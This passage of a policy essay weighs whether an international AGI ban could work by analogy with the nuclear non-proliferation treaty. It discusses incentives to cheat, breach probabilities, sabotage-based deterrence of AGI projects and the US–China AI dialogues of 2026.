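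The economic objection is weaker once a ban is in force. No company could openly sell the services of an illegal AGI, and under a treaty like MIRI's draft, people could keep using existing models. The remaining reason to cheat would be the power a government might gain from a secret AGI. But investors and employees who expect to become rich from AGI can lobby against the ban before anyone signs it. The NPT never faced this kind of opposition, because no one expected to make money by selling nuclear weapons to the public.

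Companies might support a more modest rule. Jane Vaynman, who developed the collusion account of the NPT with Andrew Coe, has worked with Tristan Volpe on a proposal for an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would enforce standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, but the cartel would not stop anyone from building a civilian AGI. Companies would have a reason to join because governments might pay more for approved systems and bar unapproved ones from their markets. Vaynman and Volpe chose this limited goal because they think ordinary arms control would give inspectors too much access to military and commercial secrets.

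Horowitz and Kahn expect that withholding the technology from a country would only delay it, because the country would then have a reason to develop its own. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could buy under license, because it was trying to build its own supply. He also thought China was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Several years could be enough for governments to agree on a ban, but only if they used the time to negotiate one.

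### Fear before a disaster

Klyman and Piliero point out that nuclear rules came after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has caused no comparable disaster. Carl Robichaud wrote in Asterisk in 2023 that AI was where nuclear science had been in the 1930s, when experts could see that the science might do harm, but anyone who described a mushroom cloud over a city would have sounded like a crank.

Fear alone did not produce an agreement to control nuclear weapons in the 1940s. The Baruch Plan failed less than a year and a half after Hiroshima. The NPT did not open for signature for another 21 years, and by then the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all built the bomb. A visible AI disaster might frighten governments into a ban, but it might also convince each of them to master the technology before its rivals did.

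Robichaud is more hopeful. He thinks supporters of AI regulation should not despair if the first rules are weak, because the nuclear rules took three decades to become strong, helped by shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret program. He gives even more weight to norms. Most members of the NPT see little military or political value in the bomb, so nobody has to force them to do without it. A similar norm against AI that escapes human control would greatly reduce inspectors' work.

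Governments would have to tighten a limit on AI training almost every year just to keep its effect the same. If the first serious AGI failure killed everyone, nobody could strengthen the rules afterward. Robichaud's argument is therefore most useful if smaller accidents come first and governments respond to them.

People who see the same evidence disagree about the danger. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Trump, speaking in China that month, called the technology "almost completely good." Wang wants researchers to change course, but he works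 for a company competing to build advanced AI.

### A few failures or none

Four states have built nuclear weapons since the NPT opened for signature in 1968: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. (Israel had its first by 1967.) Most people still consider the treaty a success. But if a single uncontrolled AGI could kill everyone, as some people believe, a ban on AGI would have to work without exception.

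Four new nuclear states emerged in 58 years, an average of one every 14.5 years. If breaches of an AGI ban occurred at random at that constant rate, the chance of no breach in *t* years would be *e*<sup>−*t*/14.5</sup>.

| Length of the ban | Chance of no breach at the nuclear rate | Average time between breaches needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 71% | 47 years |
| 10 years | 50% | 95 years |
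| 20 years | 25% | 190 years |
| 50 years | 3% | 475 years |

If a single breach would end a ban on AGI, and breaches happened as often as they did in the nuclear case, the ban would have about a 25 percent chance of lasting 20 years. For a 90 percent chance, breaches would have to be about 13 times rarer.

This calculation illustrates how high the standard is. It does not forecast how long an AGI ban would last, and there is no reason to expect AGI projects to appear at the same rate as nuclear ones. Even the nuclear rate may not have been constant, since no new state has built a bomb since 2006. If a new state built one every 14.5 years on average, a 20-year gap would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so the current gap could reflect better rules or luck.

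The estimate also depends on which cases count as failures. North Korea is the only one of the four that had joined the NPT before it built a weapon. Counting only North Korea gives one failure in 58 years, and a 71 percent chance of going 20 years without a failure. But an AGI would be just as dangerous if a country outside an AGI treaty built it.

A complete ban also increases the reward for cheating. A hundred hidden warheads would have made little difference under New START, because the United States and Russia each openly had many more, but in a world without nuclear weapons they could let one state dictate to all the others. If the first AGI brought a similar advantage, a government would be most tempted to build one when it believed everyone else had stopped.

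Supporters of a ban can reply that a government or company might break it and still fail to build AGI. Iraq, Libya and Syria all worked secretly on nuclear programs while they belonged to the NPT, and none of them got a bomb. Even a ban that lasted only ten years might be worth having if researchers used the time to learn how to make AGI safe. A ban would be much easier to sustain for ten years than permanently, but it would then serve to delay AGI, and its supporters would have to explain what they expect to be different when it ends.

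### Deterring an AGI project by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Wang proposed a way to restrain AGI projects without a treaty. Hatz describes their idea, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," as an adaptation of mutual assured destruction. The United States and China would each be able to attack the other's data centers and other essential AI infrastructure, and the threat of such an attack would deter both from trying to dominate through superintelligence.

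Threatening to damage data centers is attractive because it requires neither trust nor a signed agreement. Data centers are large and depend on outside power, which makes them easier to damage than the tunnels in Iran's nuclear program. The threat might also lead to a treaty later. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw that both would gain from limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

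But the proposal differs from nuclear deterrence because sabotage has to happen before the rival finishes. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, and the threat is believable because its submarines would survive. A state that relies on sabotage needs to know how close its rival is, which is difficult when AI improves gradually and the developer itself may not know. If the state acts too late, it fails to stop the rival, and if it acts too early, it has attacked a nuclear power over an ordinary data center.

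Governments would also try to escape the threat of attack. Mueller's chapter covers how to prevent attacks on AGI projects. A government can harden and hide its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, for example by being more open. Hiding would leave rivals uncertain, and Iraq hid its program after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. A developer could also keep copies of its model weights elsewhere, so the project might survive an attack that destroyed its chips.

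Hatz cites Seth Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Their idea conflicts with Hendrycks's, because a believable threat to retaliate makes a threat of sabotage less believable. Mueller adds that victims may not know who was behind a cyberattack or an assassination. This makes sabotage more tempting, but a government could also blame its rival for an accident and retaliate.

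Sarah Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether faster development would make such a crisis less likely. Kreps thinks the dangerous period is before AGI, when governments know little about each other's progress, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Brundage thinks that speed itself causes accidents, and that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Sabotage requires good information about the other side's progress, which governments lack in both accounts.

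### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which match closely except that the American text refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI. Neither text commits anyone to slowing AI development. According to Mint, Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

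The next round of the China–US AI dialogue was due in November. In October the Chinese commentary account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天) listed three likely topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China–US AI dialogue will discuss"), citing someone involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The governments would try to agree on what counts as a major risk, decide which incidents to report and how quickly, and bring more countries into the discussion. The list did not include a limit on training or on what a model can do.

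Bessent said on November 10 that the United States and China would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

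After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 28 neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Three days before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. The two governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news site United Daily News.

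These agreements resemble what Klyman and Piliero recommended in 2024. They argued that governments can limit how they use a technology even when they cannot stop it from spreading. They cited the American–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which requires each side to give notice of dangerous maneuvers, and suggested similar notices for AI incidents and for the start of large training runs. The United States and China have accepted notices of AI incidents in principle, but not notices of training runs, which would be much more useful for checking a ban.

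Horowitz and Kahn would model AI governance on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which coordinates the safe use of a technology that almost every country has. Governments find such arrangements easier to accept because no country has to give up a capability, but for the same reason these arrangements would not prevent AGI.

A modest institution can still grow stricter. Governments founded the IAEA eleven years before the NPT opened for signature, and much of its early work promoted nuclear energy. Both superpowers were then eager to share reactors with friendly countries, whereas the United States is now trying to keep its best AI chips away from China, the country whose cooperation a ban would need most.
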